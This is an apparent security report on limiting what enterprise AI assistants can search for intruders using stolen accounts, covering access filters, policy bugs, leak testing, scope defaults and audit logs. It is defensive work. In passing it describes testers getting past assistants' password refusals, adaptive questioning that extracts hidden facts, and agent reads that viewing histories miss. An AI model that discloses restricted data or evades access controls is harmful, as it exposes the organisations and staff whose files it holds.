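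Suppose all 2,000 employees may read 400 documents, while a finance group of 50 may read those and another 1,500. Multiplying readers by documents gives 800,000 for all staff and 95,000 for the finance group, so the method chooses a model for all staff, trained without the 1,500 additional finance documents. If an administrator requires at least 1,000 training documents, the method chooses the finance model instead. Microsoft offers a first version of this method in Copilot Tuning, its service for customers who train models on their own data.

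The method uses the permissions in place when training starts. If a finance employee later loses access to one document, then under the strict rule she must lose access to the model too, or the company must retrain it without that document. Bhatt and colleagues leave permission changes, and permissions that were wrong from the start, to future work.

### A language model as the filter

Some researchers have tried letting a language model decide who may see what, because fixed rules are tedious to maintain. In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a model reads a plain-language description of the user's role and judges whether the question, and later the finished answer, suits that role. They tested it on spells from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, where a wizard may read about some spells and a cleric about others. The correct response was to block 261 of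 the 389 test questions and answer the other 128.

The best version was right 85% of the time, against 91% for a static filter that compares the user's role with each document's tags. The counts in this table are approximations calculated from the published error rates.

| | ARBITER | Static filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 85% | 91% |
| Forbidden questions it let through, of 261 | 23 (9%) | 5 (2%) |
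| Permitted questions it blocked, of 128 | 35 (28%) | 32 (25%) |

The two systems differed by only six points in accuracy, but ARBITER let through more than four times as many forbidden questions as the static filter. Some of the static filter's errors would also be rarer in a company, because they occurred when the model answered from its general knowledge of the game, and it has no such knowledge of a company's private files.

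An intruder can ask forbidden questions as often as they like. If each one has an independent 9% chance of being answered, ten questions give a 61% chance of at least one leak, and thirty give 94%. Lorenzo and colleagues acknowledge that their system may not suit places where even a few leaks are unacceptable.

They used small models that run on a company's own computers, and stronger models do better. *Contextual Candour* (2026) tested a model whose input mixed sensitive and harmless material. Its leakage rate was 46.5% when it only followed a written policy, 33.8% when the same model also checked the finished answers, and 10.4% when the stronger GPT-5.1 did the checking. Training a model for the task lowered the rate to 6.3%. The best current models would probably leak less than GPT-5.1, but a program that checks a user's identity against a list has no error rate of this kind.

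Filters that infer permissions also work less well when users don't know insider vocabulary. Liu and colleagues report that one company filter's recall, the share of restricted cases it caught, fell to 74% when questions left out the project's name. New employees and intruders ask such questions because they don't know the name. A model may still be useful as an extra check behind the permission rules, for example to flag a salary table saved in the wrong folder.

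### When a protective policy failed

In early 2026, a control in Copilot failed while permissions kept working. Microsoft lets companies set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from using items with a given sensitivity label. On 21 January, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential despite such a policy. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and blamed a coding error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

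*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports Microsoft's statement to ITPro that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". Microsoft added that Copilot had not behaved as intended, since the product should exclude protected content. Both statements can be true because Copilot didn't show one employee's mail to another, but it did let anyone in control of an account ask about confidential mail that the company had tried to keep out of Copilot. An intruder could therefore search that mail with less effort, which the policy was meant to prevent.

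The bug did not affect the inbox, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that a sent reply presumably includes the earlier messages in the thread, so incoming mail may also have been exposed. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. It later deployed a configuration update to business customers worldwide but didn't disclose how many organisations were affected, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*.

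Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a simple check of the policy. Its author sent an email about an invented project, labelled it confidential and asked Copilot about the project. The fix had already arrived, and Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents. The fault had affected his organisation, but he hadn't noticed until a reader's comment alerted him. He says Sent Items seems an easy place to test.

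### Testing before launch

A company can't rely on published success rates to decide whether its assistant is safe. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 56 studies whose main contribution was a defence. They put 19 of these under access control and confidentiality, but describe only two of the 19 as enforcing who may read what. The rest mostly rely on encryption, deliberate noise and similar methods. They also found no standard test for comparing defences. In Liu and colleagues' review, 92% of papers reported that their method improved protection, and researchers almost always tested their own defences. Only 16 of the 118 papers considered an attacker who is an authorised user, which is how an intruder with a stolen account appears to the assistant.

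A company's own test needs accounts of different rank. Five would do: a new purchasing clerk, the marketing employee who changed jobs, a finance manager, an executive and an outside contractor. Testers then plant harmless documents, each containing one invented fact that appears nowhere else, such as the colour of chairs that a fictitious committee has ordered. They should cover at least eight places:

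- a restricted document library
- a locked folder on an otherwise open site
- a private OneDrive
- the inbox, Sent Items and Drafts of a mailbox
- the ticketing and chat systems behind the connectors

Testers should also give some of the documents the label that the company's policy excludes.

At least one account must have permission to read each fact. If the finance manager also gets no answer about the chairs, the search has missed the document, and the clerk's empty answer doesn't show that the permissions work. For excluded items, an unlabelled copy containing a different fact provides the same check.

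Testers should look for hidden facts in any wording and ask follow-up questions. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a filter that removed copied phrases eliminated long verbatim copying, but a questioner who adapted to the answers still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts within three questions.

Testing five accounts against eight places with five questions each makes 200 trials. If leaks were random, finding none would give 95% confidence that the true leak rate is below about 1.5%. But permission faults are seldom random. The CW1226324 fault affected two mail folders and apparently no others, so a thousand questions about the inbox would have missed it. Testing another place is therefore more useful than asking more questions about the same one.

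Some faults need their own tests. To measure the permission delay, testers remove the marketing employee's access to a planted file, then ask about it every fifteen minutes, in both a new conversation and an old one, until the fact stops appearing in the answers. To test shared answers, they have the executive ask about a restricted fact in a chat that includes the clerk. For a fine-tuned model, they compare the list of users with the permissions on the training documents, because questioning a model can't show that it hasn't learned something.

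The company should settle the consequences before anyone sees the results.

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| An account obtains a planted fact that it may not read | No launch until someone finds the cause and the whole test passes again |
| The assistant uses an item that a policy excludes | No launch if the company relies on that policy |
| Removed access still works after a limit set in advance, such as one hour | That source stays out of the assistant |
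| No log shows which person asked | That connector stays off |
| A shared answer contains a fact that one reader may not see | The assistant stays out of shared chats and documents |
| Someone can use a fine-tuned model without access to all its training documents | That person loses the model |
| The assistant reveals only that a restricted document exists | No launch for sources where a title alone would do harm, such as a redundancy plan |

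If the assistant quotes a real file that the user shouldn't have permission to read, but does, the permission checks have worked and the file goes on the clean-up list.

A short version of the test should run automatically every day after launch, and the full version after each major update or new connector. In the CW1226324 case, the fix was still rolling out as of the 10 February status update, about three weeks after the first customer reports. A daily question about one labelled email in Sent Items would have shown an affected company the fault within a day.

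## Choosing what the assistant may search by default

An assistant that passes all these tests still searches nearly everything a stolen account can open, because enforcing permissions correctly doesn't narrow them. To narrow the search, an administrator has to set the retrieval scope, which can range from everything the user can open to access for a single task.

### Everything the user can open

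By default, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches every SharePoint site the user can open, except those an administrator excludes. Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* describes a similar default for the system that finds company material for Gemini, with all four sources (Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat) switched on. Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) recommends leaving them on so that the AI features work well.

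OpenAI's default depends on the customer's plan. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, apps, which include connectors, start on in ChatGPT Business. New Enterprise and education customers start with a selected set, and later additions generally stay off until an administrator reviews them. Smaller companies presumably tend to choose Business, so the customers least likely to have a security team get the wider default.

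Honest users lose nothing under this default, and the scope needs no upkeep, but permissions are then the only limit on what an intruder can search. Before the clean-up, an intruder with the marketing employee's account could search all 11,000 of her sensitive files, including the five with working passwords.

ChatGPT and Claude usually require each employee to connect her own SharePoint or Drive account before they can search it. If she hasn't, an intruder in her ChatGPT account can't search the company's files from there without another sign-in. Copilot doesn't require this step because the employee's Microsoft sign-in already covers her files.

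### The user's own and recent files

A narrower default limits the assistant to the user's mail, her own files and files she has opened recently. The marketing employee opened 220 of the 11,000 sensitive files she can access in 90 days, so an intruder using her assistant could search about 2% of them. Those files may well include the website login, which she needs for her work, and the intruder could still learn from her mail who approves which invoices.

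An assistant that searches only the files an employee has recently opened is least useful to new employees. It would have found nothing for the purchasing employee who asked about the office move, because she had never opened a file about it. The list of recent files updates itself, so it needs almost no upkeep.

No major vendor seems to ship this default. Google's customers can come close by turning off Drive as a source. Gemini then stops searching Drive but still reads a file that the user names, so an intruder has to know which file to ask about. Administrators can apply the change to a single department, and Google warns that it may not take effect for up to 48 hours. The setting doesn't apply to the Gemini app or to NotebookLM, Google's research tool, which have separate controls.

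Administrators can also easily choose the wrong setting. A separate setting turns off Gemini's features inside one app, but Google notes that users can still reach that app's data through Gemini elsewhere. For example, with Gemini off in Drive, someone in Gmail can still ask about a Drive file.

### An approved list of sites

Microsoft's version of an approved list is Restricted SharePoint Search. It is off by default, and its list starts empty. According to Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*, once an administrator turns it on, Copilot and organisation-wide search cover only:

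- up to 100 approved sites, for users who have permission to open them
- the user's own OneDrive files, chats, emails and calendars
- files from SharePoint sites she visits often, files shared directly with her, and files she has viewed, edited or created, up to the last 2,000 items in total

The restriction takes effect within an hour and applies to everyone, including staff without Copilot. Searches started inside a site work as before.

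The ongoing work is checking each site's permissions before approving it. If the company approves the sales sites because the sales team needs them, the marketing employee's leftover access lets anyone using her account search them too. Hub sites, which group related sites, need particular care. A hub counts as one of the 100, but approving it also admits every site associated with it, which could include dozens that nobody has checked.

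Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026) set 31 July 2026 as the last day to turn the feature on and 31 January 2027 as the day it stops working. Microsoft won't move customers' settings to the replacement, and warns that hidden content may become discoverable. A company that relies on its list and does nothing will then go from searching at most 100 approved sites to searching all its sites.

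*Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027* (Berry, 2026) describes Restricted SharePoint Search as a temporary measure that was never going to scale. But its replacement excludes sites instead of approving them. A company with 3,000 sites, 100 of them approved, would have to exclude the other 2,900 to keep the same scope.

Other products still offer approved lists. OpenAI's *SharePoint app and setup in ChatGPT* describes a list of permitted site collections that OpenAI enforces itself. Microsoft has a permission that limits an outside app to selected sites, but ChatGPT's live SharePoint search doesn't support it, so the customer has to give ChatGPT access to every site the user can open and rely on OpenAI's filter.

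Glean, which sells search across a company's systems, has lists of allowed and denied SharePoint sites, and a denial overrides an approval. Glean treats an empty allowed list as no limit. In ChatGPT's Google Drive app, an explicitly empty list of allowed drives blocks every shared drive, but clearing the lists in ChatGPT's Microsoft Teams app removes their restrictions. An administrator who empties a list should therefore test what the assistant can search afterward.

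### Everything except excluded sites

Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery tool hides a SharePoint site's files from organisation-wide search and Copilot's chat, according to *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*. It is off by default, and administrators turn it on for individual sites. It doesn't change permissions, so anyone who could open a file still can.

Users can still find the files by searching inside the site or through Microsoft 365's activity feed and recommendations, and Copilot can still summarise a document that the user has open in Word. The setting can't cover OneDrive. It may take over a week to apply on a site with more than 500,000 items, which makes it a poor emergency measure for a company's largest archives.

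Until this summer, files that a user had recently viewed, edited or shared also appeared in her searches even if they sat on an excluded site. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it would close this gap, and in August Microsoft (2026) moved the expected completion date to late September. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026), the change is unlikely to have a dramatic effect. It may matter more for stolen accounts, because the old exception kept payroll files searchable for the people who worked on them. The change removes that route for an intruder with a payroll clerk's account, but it also stops the clerk from asking Copilot to find last month's payroll file.

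Microsoft tested the exclusion before the change. In results dated 18 May 2026, it asked Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to summarise a file, giving each the file's name and link. When the file was on an excluded site, all four could find it if the user had recently used it, and none could otherwise. Microsoft sells one of the four products and seems to have run few trials, but it had little reason to invent a result in which its rivals did as well as Copilot.

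Somebody must keep a list of sites and add new sensitive ones as they appear. Administrators can delegate the setting to site administrators, who must give a reason for each change, and Microsoft's audit log records it.

Google offers a control for single files instead. According to Google's *What controls Gemini’s access to Workspace data*, Gemini can't read a Drive file whose owner has stopped the user from downloading, copying and printing it. Unlike Microsoft's exclusion, that restriction also hinders bulk copying.

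### Everything except labelled documents

An administrator can also write a rule in Purview that stops Copilot from using items with chosen sensitivity labels, but no such rule exists by default. Microsoft does supply a default Copilot policy, but it checks only what users type, for data such as card and passport numbers. It runs in simulation mode by default, so it records matches and blocks nothing. An administrator who sees it listed could easily assume that it protects files.

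According to Microsoft, a label rule stops Copilot from reading an item's content, but the item may still appear among the sources Copilot cites. A title such as "Redundancies, March" could therefore still reveal sensitive information. Office 365 for IT Pros says the rule also hides the file's metadata, which doesn't match Microsoft's account, so a company concerned about titles should test this itself. A label without a rule protects less. TonyRedmond (2025), in *Why Copilot Access to “Restricted” Passwords Isn’t as Big an Issue*, points out that labelled files can still turn up in Copilot's searches because the label doesn't protect their metadata.

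The rule doesn't cover emails sent before 1 January 2025 or calendar invitations, and Purview can't scan files that a user uploads with a question. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity-labeled files* (2026) describes this spring's extension of the rule to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored, including on laptops. Changes to a rule take up to four hours to apply. A software fault can also make the rule fail, as CW1226324 showed.

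Labels are attractive mainly because they stay with the file. If someone copies a labelled payroll spreadsheet to an ordinary team site, a site exclusion no longer covers it, but the label rule still does. Donthini (2026), in *Rovo Enhances SharePoint & OneDrive Connector with Sensitivity Label Blocking*, makes a similar case for the label rules in Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, which apply whichever site holds the file.

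Honest users lose Copilot's help only with the labelled material. Microsoft has announced a standard message that appears when a policy has kept content from Copilot. Employees who see it will know to look elsewhere, but an intruder would also learn from it that there is restricted content to look for.

A Purview rule for Copilot doesn't protect the same files from other assistants. In Microsoft's May tests, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all read a labelled file that the rule had blocked in Copilot. The tests covered only Microsoft's rule, and a company has to configure the other assistants' own settings separately. OpenAI lets administrators exclude labels in SharePoint, Teams and Outlook. For Outlook they must add each sublabel separately, and the setting doesn't check labels inside attachments. Glean can leave labelled documents out of its index, but its staff must turn the feature on for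 each customer.

### One connector at a time

A company can start with a single system and add others as each one passes its tests. An intruder then can't use the assistant to search the ticketing system, for example, until somebody has decided to connect it. Employees get less complete answers in the meantime, and an administrator has to approve and test each new connector.

Anthropic's products come close to this default. Anthropic's *Use enterprise search* describes a company-wide search that is nominally on for Team and Enterprise customers but does nothing until an Owner, the customer's top administrator, sets it up. Setup requires at least one connector for documents and one for chat, so a company can't start with documents alone. Employees then sign in to each service themselves.

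Slack's search of other applications was off by default for most organisations in 2025, but Slack noted that it might switch on automatically for customers who already used the Google Drive or Microsoft file apps in Slack. An administrator may so find it running without having turned it on.

Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* describes a beta feature that removes the separate sign-ins. An administrator approves a connector once, for everyone or for one pilot team, and employees receive it when they first log in. An intruder with one stolen session may then be able to open several systems without signing in again. Defenders can remove an employee's access centrally, but an existing connection lasts until its token expires or someone revokes it. Employees can still add personal connectors, so the administrator's list may be incomplete.

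Turning off a search feature may not disconnect the systems behind it. OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may use connected apps automatically even when the user hasn't selected company knowledge.

### Access for one task

The narrowest default gives the assistant access to a site only while an employee needs it. For example, an employee asks for the merger files, a colleague approves, and the assistant's access ends that evening.

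None of the products described above seems to offer this as a complete feature. ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting comes closest, since it makes ChatGPT ask before reading anything from a connected app. But whoever is using the session can approve the request, including an intruder. To stop an intruder who is using a stolen account, the approval has to come from someone else or require a fresh sign-in.

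Temporary access could make an intruder much less likely to reach a sensitive site. Suppose an employee gets access to the site for eight hours once a month, and an intruder holds her account for 48 hours. A month has about 730 hours, so the chance that the two periods overlap is (48 + 8) / 730, or about 8%, compared with 100% if her access is permanent.

The cost comes from reviewing approval requests. If 2,000 employees each make one request a month and each request takes five minutes to review, the reviews take 167 hours a month, or about $8,300 at $50 an hour. Busy approvers would probably soon agree to everything. For a team of 20 working on a merger, reviews at the same rate take under two hours a month, and the approver knows who should be asking.

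### What each rule does to 23,000 files

Cyera's count of 23,000 sensitive files open to every employee has the weaknesses of any vendor's figure, but it serves for comparing rules. Assume that an invented company has exactly 23,000 such files and that:

- 3% carry a label, as Cyera's figure for unlabelled data implies
- the label rule names every label in use
- the files sit on 300 sites, and 60 of those sites hold 80% of them
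- none of the files is in OneDrive, which site exclusion can't cover

| Rule | Files hidden from the assistant | Files still searchable |
|---|---|---|
| Label rule, every label correct | 690 | 22,310 |
| Label rule, 17% of labels correct | 117 | 22,883 |
| Exclusion of the 60 sites | 18,400 | 4,600 |
| Exclusion and label rule together | 18,538 | 4,462 |

A label rule therefore covers at most 690 files. The second row shows the result if the rule misses the 83% of labels that Cyera found wrong or too lenient. More labelling would help only up to a point, because Cyera estimates that about 40% of file types, including images, ZIP archives and code files, can't carry a label. If those types also made up 40% of the files, which Cyera doesn't claim, perfect labelling of everything else would still leave 9,200 files searchable.

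The 4,600 estimate depends on the files being concentrated in a small share of the sites, which no published figure supports or contradicts. If they were spread evenly over the 300 sites, excluding 60 sites would leave 18,400 files. A company should check the distribution in its own audit before deciding how many sites to exclude.

An intruder may still find a password when 80% of the files are hidden. Suppose ten of the 23,000 files contain working passwords, scattered at random. The chance that all ten are on excluded sites is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, which leaves an 89% chance that the assistant can search at least one. If all ten are on one IT site, excluding that site hides them all.

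### Hiding files or fixing permissions

All 23,000 files remain open to anyone who goes to them directly, so critics of hiding argue that only fixing permissions helps. Office 365 IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) recalls Delve, an earlier Microsoft app that became notorious for showing people sensitive documents. It blames careless permissions, usually on whole sites, rather than the app. On this view, hiding a site leaves the cause in place and doesn't hinder an intruder who copies everything. Hiding may also remove the pressure to fix permissions, since embarrassing answers stop appearing.

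Supporters reply that hiding sites is worthwhile because it takes an afternoon, while fixing access takes months. In *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Ke and Minasyan (2026) describe Microsoft's approach, in which a company finds its riskiest sites, applies interim protections to reduce exposure through Copilot, and then fixes access. Although Office 365 IT Pros criticizes careless permissions, it now ranks Restricted Content Discovery among the most important controls for a Copilot deployment.

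Suppose a clean-up closes the 23,000 files at a steady pace over 12 weeks. On average, 11,500 files are open during that time, which makes 138,000 file-weeks of exposure. If the company also hides the 60 sites from the assistant after the first week, and the clean-up proceeds equally fast on hidden and visible sites, exposure through the assistant falls by two thirds, to about 45,000 file-weeks. Hiding the sites would take perhaps five hours, at five minutes a site. The exclusions add little once the clean-up ends. If the clean-up never happens, the assistant can still search the 4,600 files on other sites, and all 23,000 stay open.

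Hiding sites from the assistant helps most at a company that already blocks mass downloads, because hiding doesn't prevent bulk copying. Suppose the hidden sites hold 80% of the value of the account with an expected yield of $100. An attacker using the assistant then finds $20 worth of material for $25 of labour and loses money, but copying everything is still profitable.

Intruders can't always directly open files that are hidden from the assistant. In the Pen Test Partners test, according to Office 365 for IT Pros, SharePoint refused to open a password spreadsheet in the browser, but Copilot displayed the passwords stored in it. The assistant may be the easiest way to read a file like that, so hiding the file from it makes the contents harder to reach.

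Microsoft also offers a middle option, Restricted Access Control, which limits a site to chosen groups. Ke and Minasyan explain that it overrides looser permissions on individual files. It stops everyone else from opening files directly or reading them through Copilot, and administrators don't have to fix permissions file by file, but it also locks out anyone they forgot to include. In Microsoft's May tests, Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude couldn't read a restricted file for a user outside the allowed group, but Claude gave a high-level summary based on search metadata. Microsoft (2026) has since announced that Microsoft 365 search will also apply the restriction to its results, which may have closed that leak.

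The case for both hiding sites and cleaning them up is stronger than the case for either alone, provided that the company gives each exclusion an end date. The critics are right that few temporary exclusions would end without one. An administrator who hides 60 sites could put a clean-up deadline and the name of the person responsible in each site's record.

### Defaults for different organisations

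For a typical company with Copilot and an unfinished clean-up, the best starting point is to let Copilot search everything except the sites that the company's audit flags, and to keep connectors off until they pass their tests. A label rule is a useful second layer but shouldn't be the main one while so few files have labels. The right default depends on the company's size, its other controls and its data.

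| Organisation or data | Suggested default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with a few dozen sites | Fix permissions first, then let the assistant search everything | Reasoning: the clean-up is short enough to finish before launch |
| Large company, clean-up unfinished | Everything except flagged sites, each with an end date | Measured that exclusion hides files the user hasn't recently used; the share of files it hides is an assumption |
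| Company that blocks mass downloads and catches intruders within hours | An approved list, if the product has one; otherwise generous exclusions | Reasoning from the cost model |
| Company that allows mass downloads | Flagged sites excluded, but download limits and permissions come first | Reasoning, supported by intrusions in which attackers copied files in bulk |
| Hospital, law firm or other holder of separate client records | Each client's site open only to the team that handles it | Measured that Copilot obeys Restricted Access Control; the rest is reasoning |
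| Payroll, board papers, mergers | Restricted Access Control and site exclusion, with a label rule for copies | Measured for each control separately; reasoning for the combination |
| Passwords and keys | No scope is safe; move them and change them | Measured: testers found passwords through assistants |
| Handbooks, policies, training material | Everything | Reasoning: little value to an intruder, daily value to staff |

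"Measured" here mostly refers to Microsoft's May tests, which used one simple request under conditions Microsoft chose. They show whether a control works on a file. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of thefts at companies with wide and narrow search scopes, so the claim that a narrower default reduces losses rests entirely on reasoning.

Executives and finance staff might need a narrower search scope than everyone else, since their mail and files are worth more to attackers. Google's source settings can apply to a department or group, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's larger plans let administrators assign connectors by role. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery applies to a site for all users, so it can't narrow the search for only one team.

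### Signs that the scope is too narrow

Microsoft warns that overusing Restricted Content Discovery makes Copilot's answers inaccurate or incomplete. Employees will notice this before the administrator does, and those who can't get answers from the company's assistant may put company files into another one.

New connections to outside tools are the clearest sign of too many exclusions. Office 365 IT Pros' *How to Stop Microsoft 365 Users Uploading SharePoint Online and OneDrive* (2025) explains that, where a company lets users approve apps, the first employee who connects OneDrive to ChatGPT creates an entry for the app in Entra, Microsoft's identity system, with permission to read items in all site collections. If these entries multiply soon after a batch of exclusions, the administrator has probably excluded too much. Blocking user approvals stops these connections, but an employee can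 still download a file and upload it to a personal account, where the company's logs and labels no longer help.

Another sign is staff copying documents from an excluded site into an ordinary team site so that Copilot can find them. The copies get looser permissions than the originals, and anyone who steals an account on that team can search them, so the company is more exposed than it was before the exclusion. Comparing file names or hashes between excluded and ordinary sites once a month would find these copies.

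An administrator can also measure the loss directly. Before changing the scope, the company collects 50 routine questions from different teams and records how many the assistant answers correctly. Suppose it answers 44 before the change and 30 after. The company can then trace the 14 lost answers to the excluded sites. If ten of them involve one site of travel policies and supplier contacts, the company can fix that site's permissions and restore it first. Repeated requests for the same exception, or a fall in assistant use in only one department, also point to this kind of site.

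## Detecting and containing a search by a stolen account

An intruder with a stolen account can search everything within whatever scope the company has chosen until someone stops them. Some controls act before the first question, and others limit what the intruder can ask. After that, the company must notice the search and close the account quickly.

### From the sign-in to the answer

Phishing-resistant sign-in uses a cryptographic key, stored on a phone, laptop or USB device, that works only with the genuine sign-in page. A fake page collects nothing an attacker can reuse. The employee also has no prompt to approve by mistake. Storm-2949 got into its victims' accounts when they approved such prompts. Phishing-resistant sign-in doesn't help if malware on the employee's laptop copies the session token after a genuine sign-in, or if a caller persuades the help desk to register a new key.

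Microsoft explains how to require this kind of sign-in for Copilot. An administrator first has to add Copilot to the list of services a policy can name, and should test the policy in report-only mode before enforcing it. These policies cover the standalone Copilot but not the Copilot inside programs such as Word, so a company that tightens the rules only for the standalone version leaves an easier way in through those programs. Applying the policies to all of Microsoft 365 closes that gap and also hinders an intruder who copies files without using Copilot.

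A company can also admit only approved devices. This stops an intruder who signs in from their own computer, but not one who controls the employee's laptop remotely, and a token stolen from an approved laptop may already carry the approval. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* includes sample records of someone opening Copilot from unmanaged devices with no access policy applied. Those records came from a test system, but an administrator can look for the same pattern in the company's own sign-in records.

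Microsoft's sample policies require an approved device only when a user's insider risk is moderate, and block Copilot when it is elevated. That rating depends on the employee's recent behavior, so it may well not rise in the first half hour of an outsider's access. Sign-in risk rates the sign-in itself, so it suits stolen accounts better. *Control 2.3*, from a guide to Copilot for financial firms, recommends blocking Copilot when sign-in risk is medium or high.

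A fresh identity check before a sensitive search would stop an intruder who has the session but not the key. However, Microsoft's policies apply when someone opens Copilot and can't be limited to questions on sensitive subjects such as payroll, so the company would have to check everyone, or everyone in certain jobs. If 10,000 employees each did three ten-second checks a day, the checks would take 83 hours of staff time daily. For 200 people in finance and senior management, they would take less than two hours.

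Limits on query volume work mainly against bulk reading. If each answer draws on ten files and the company allows 50 questions an hour, reading all 11,000 of the marketing employee's sensitive files through the assistant would take at least 22 hours. An intruder looking for a password might need only 20 questions, so a limit low enough to stop them would also stop a busy employee. Limits should matter more as assistants start to run long series of searches by themselves.

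Finally, the assistant can refuse requests for stored passwords. A refusal may deter a curious employee or a careless intruder, but Pen Test Partners' testers got past refusals. The model also has little besides the wording of a request to judge it by, and new employees have honest reasons to ask for a shared login. A password can also appear in the answer to a harmless question about door badges, and an intruder who knows which file holds it can open the file directly. Refusals therefore don't replace moving passwords out of documents.

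### What the records contain

Microsoft 365 keeps several records of a Copilot search, and an investigator needs more than one of them.

| Record | What it holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| General audit log | User, time, application, files and emails accessed, their sensitivity labels, any access that a policy blocked | The text of questions and answers |
| Sign-in log | Device, location, whether an access policy applied | Anything about the search |
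| eDiscovery and Data Security Posture Management (DSPM) for AI | Text of questions and answers | Text that the company has chosen not to keep |
| A file's viewing history | People who opened the file directly | Files read through an agent, in Pen Test Partners' test |

According to Microsoft, its audit log covers its own Copilots without extra setup if a company has auditing switched on. To log AI products from other companies, the customer must turn on separate pay-as-you-go billing, and Microsoft keeps those records for 180 days. A company that uses both Copilot and ChatGPT may therefore be able to reconstruct an intruder's searches in only one of them.

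The audit log identifies each question and answer by a number and doesn't include the text. Microsoft directs administrators who need to read the text to its content search or to DSPM for AI, a tool in the Purview suite. Splunk, which sells monitoring tools, says the text is kept separate because questions can contain private information that ordinary administrators shouldn't see, and because an intruder who took over an administrator's account could otherwise collect everyone's questions from the log.

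Colleagues look at a file's viewing history, and a payroll clerk who notices that someone in purchasing has opened the salary file may well report it. When Barradell-Johns's team read a file through an agent, neither the file's history nor the account owner's list of recent files showed it. Administrators' monitoring tools do show which files an agent used, but only to people who know to look there.

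In August 2025 Zack Korman reported that Copilot could use a file in an answer without the audit log recording the file's name. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested Microsoft's fix and found that the log now included the names. If a file's name is missing from records made before the fix, an intruder may still have obtained information from that file.

According to an undated Microsoft training page, there are further gaps in the audit log. It doesn't identify the device, and it doesn't cover Copilot in Teams when transcripts are off. The page also lists administrative changes to Copilot as missing, but Microsoft's main documentation now says the log records them, so some of the list is probably out of date. A company can check which gaps remain by asking Copilot a few questions from a known laptop and reading the resulting records.

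Monitoring software can also lose access to the records. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* reports that an app that read Copilot interactions from a mailbox folder stopped working after Microsoft blocked access to the folder. A newer interface supplies the same data. A daily check that new records are still arriving would catch this kind of failure.

### Keeping the text of questions

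Employees ask an assistant things they would not tell the IT department. They may ask about sick leave for a particular illness, or for help with a complaint about their manager. Anyone with access to the stored text can read all of it, including these questions, and staff who know this may use an outside product instead.

Stored records also create legal work. Office 365 IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that opponents in a lawsuit could demand files Copilot consulted for a user, even briefly.

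Microsoft says that a company can use retention policies to prevent the storage of message text from agents built in Copilot Studio, its tool for making custom agents, while still keeping audit records. Investigators would then know which files an agent consulted, which is enough to decide which passwords to replace, but not what the agent told the intruder about those files.

Short retention works best for quick thefts. Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage cases was 122 days, so a company that deletes the text of questions after 30 days would have lost the earliest ones in most of those cases. Keeping the text for a few months seems a reasonable compromise if each request to read it names one account and one reason and needs a second person's approval.

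### Microsoft's investigation playbook

Microsoft's June 2026 playbook for investigating Copilot and its Azure AI services describes a sequence of scope, context and signal. Suppose the purchasing clerk's company learns on Tuesday that a criminal has been selling the clerk's account.

To establish the scope, the investigator checks who used the assistant, when and through which service. The investigator lists the clerk's Copilot activity since the last sign-in the clerk recognises, and finds 24 questions asked between 21:02 and 21:31 on Monday, when the clerk was at home with her laptop closed.

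Context covers what the assistant opened. According to TechInformed, investigators following the playbook use the referenced files, emails and calendar items to work out how far the damage may extend, and check unusual ones against data-protection records. Here the assistant drew on 140 files to answer the 24 questions. The clerk uses about 30 of them in her work, and the rest include the Heron folder.

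Only then does the investigator weigh signals such as an attempt to manipulate the assistant, unusual usage or an exposed credential. This order makes sense because each signal is weak evidence on its own. TechInformed reports that the playbook treats a jailbreak flag, which marks an apparent attempt to bypass the assistant's safety rules, as only a potential attack. The playbook also treats more than 50 Copilot events per user in an hour as worth checking, but power users, automated workflows and testing can all produce that many.

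The intruder using the clerk's account would have triggered neither, because they asked 24 ordinary questions and used no tricks. The playbook seems most useful once a company already suspects an account, and less useful for finding that account. It also assumes a well-equipped security team, since it depends on Purview, two Defender products and Sentinel, Microsoft's system for collecting and analysing security records. Microsoft charges for the Copilot data that a company sends to Sentinel.

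The first step can fail with custom agents. The playbook flags those that people can use without signing in, because investigators may be unable to tell who asked the questions.

### Three hundred false alarms

To find a stolen account that nobody suspects, a company needs a rule that flags unusual use. If it has 10,000 users and the rule flags 0.1% of them each day, analysts receive 10 alerts a day, or about 300 a month, for perhaps one stolen account. Checking each alert for 15 minutes takes 75 hours a month and costs $3,750 at $50 an hour. After several weeks of false alarms, the analysts will probably spend less than 15 minutes on the alert for the stolen account.

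In *Modeling User Search Behavior for Masquerade Detection*, Ben Salem and Stolfo started from the idea that people search their own files narrowly because they know them, while a stranger searches widely. They recorded 18 computer science students using their own computers for about four days each. Other students then had 15 minutes at a supposed colleague's computer to find anything they could use for financial gain. Software trained only on each owner's normal searching detected all the simulated intruders, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%.

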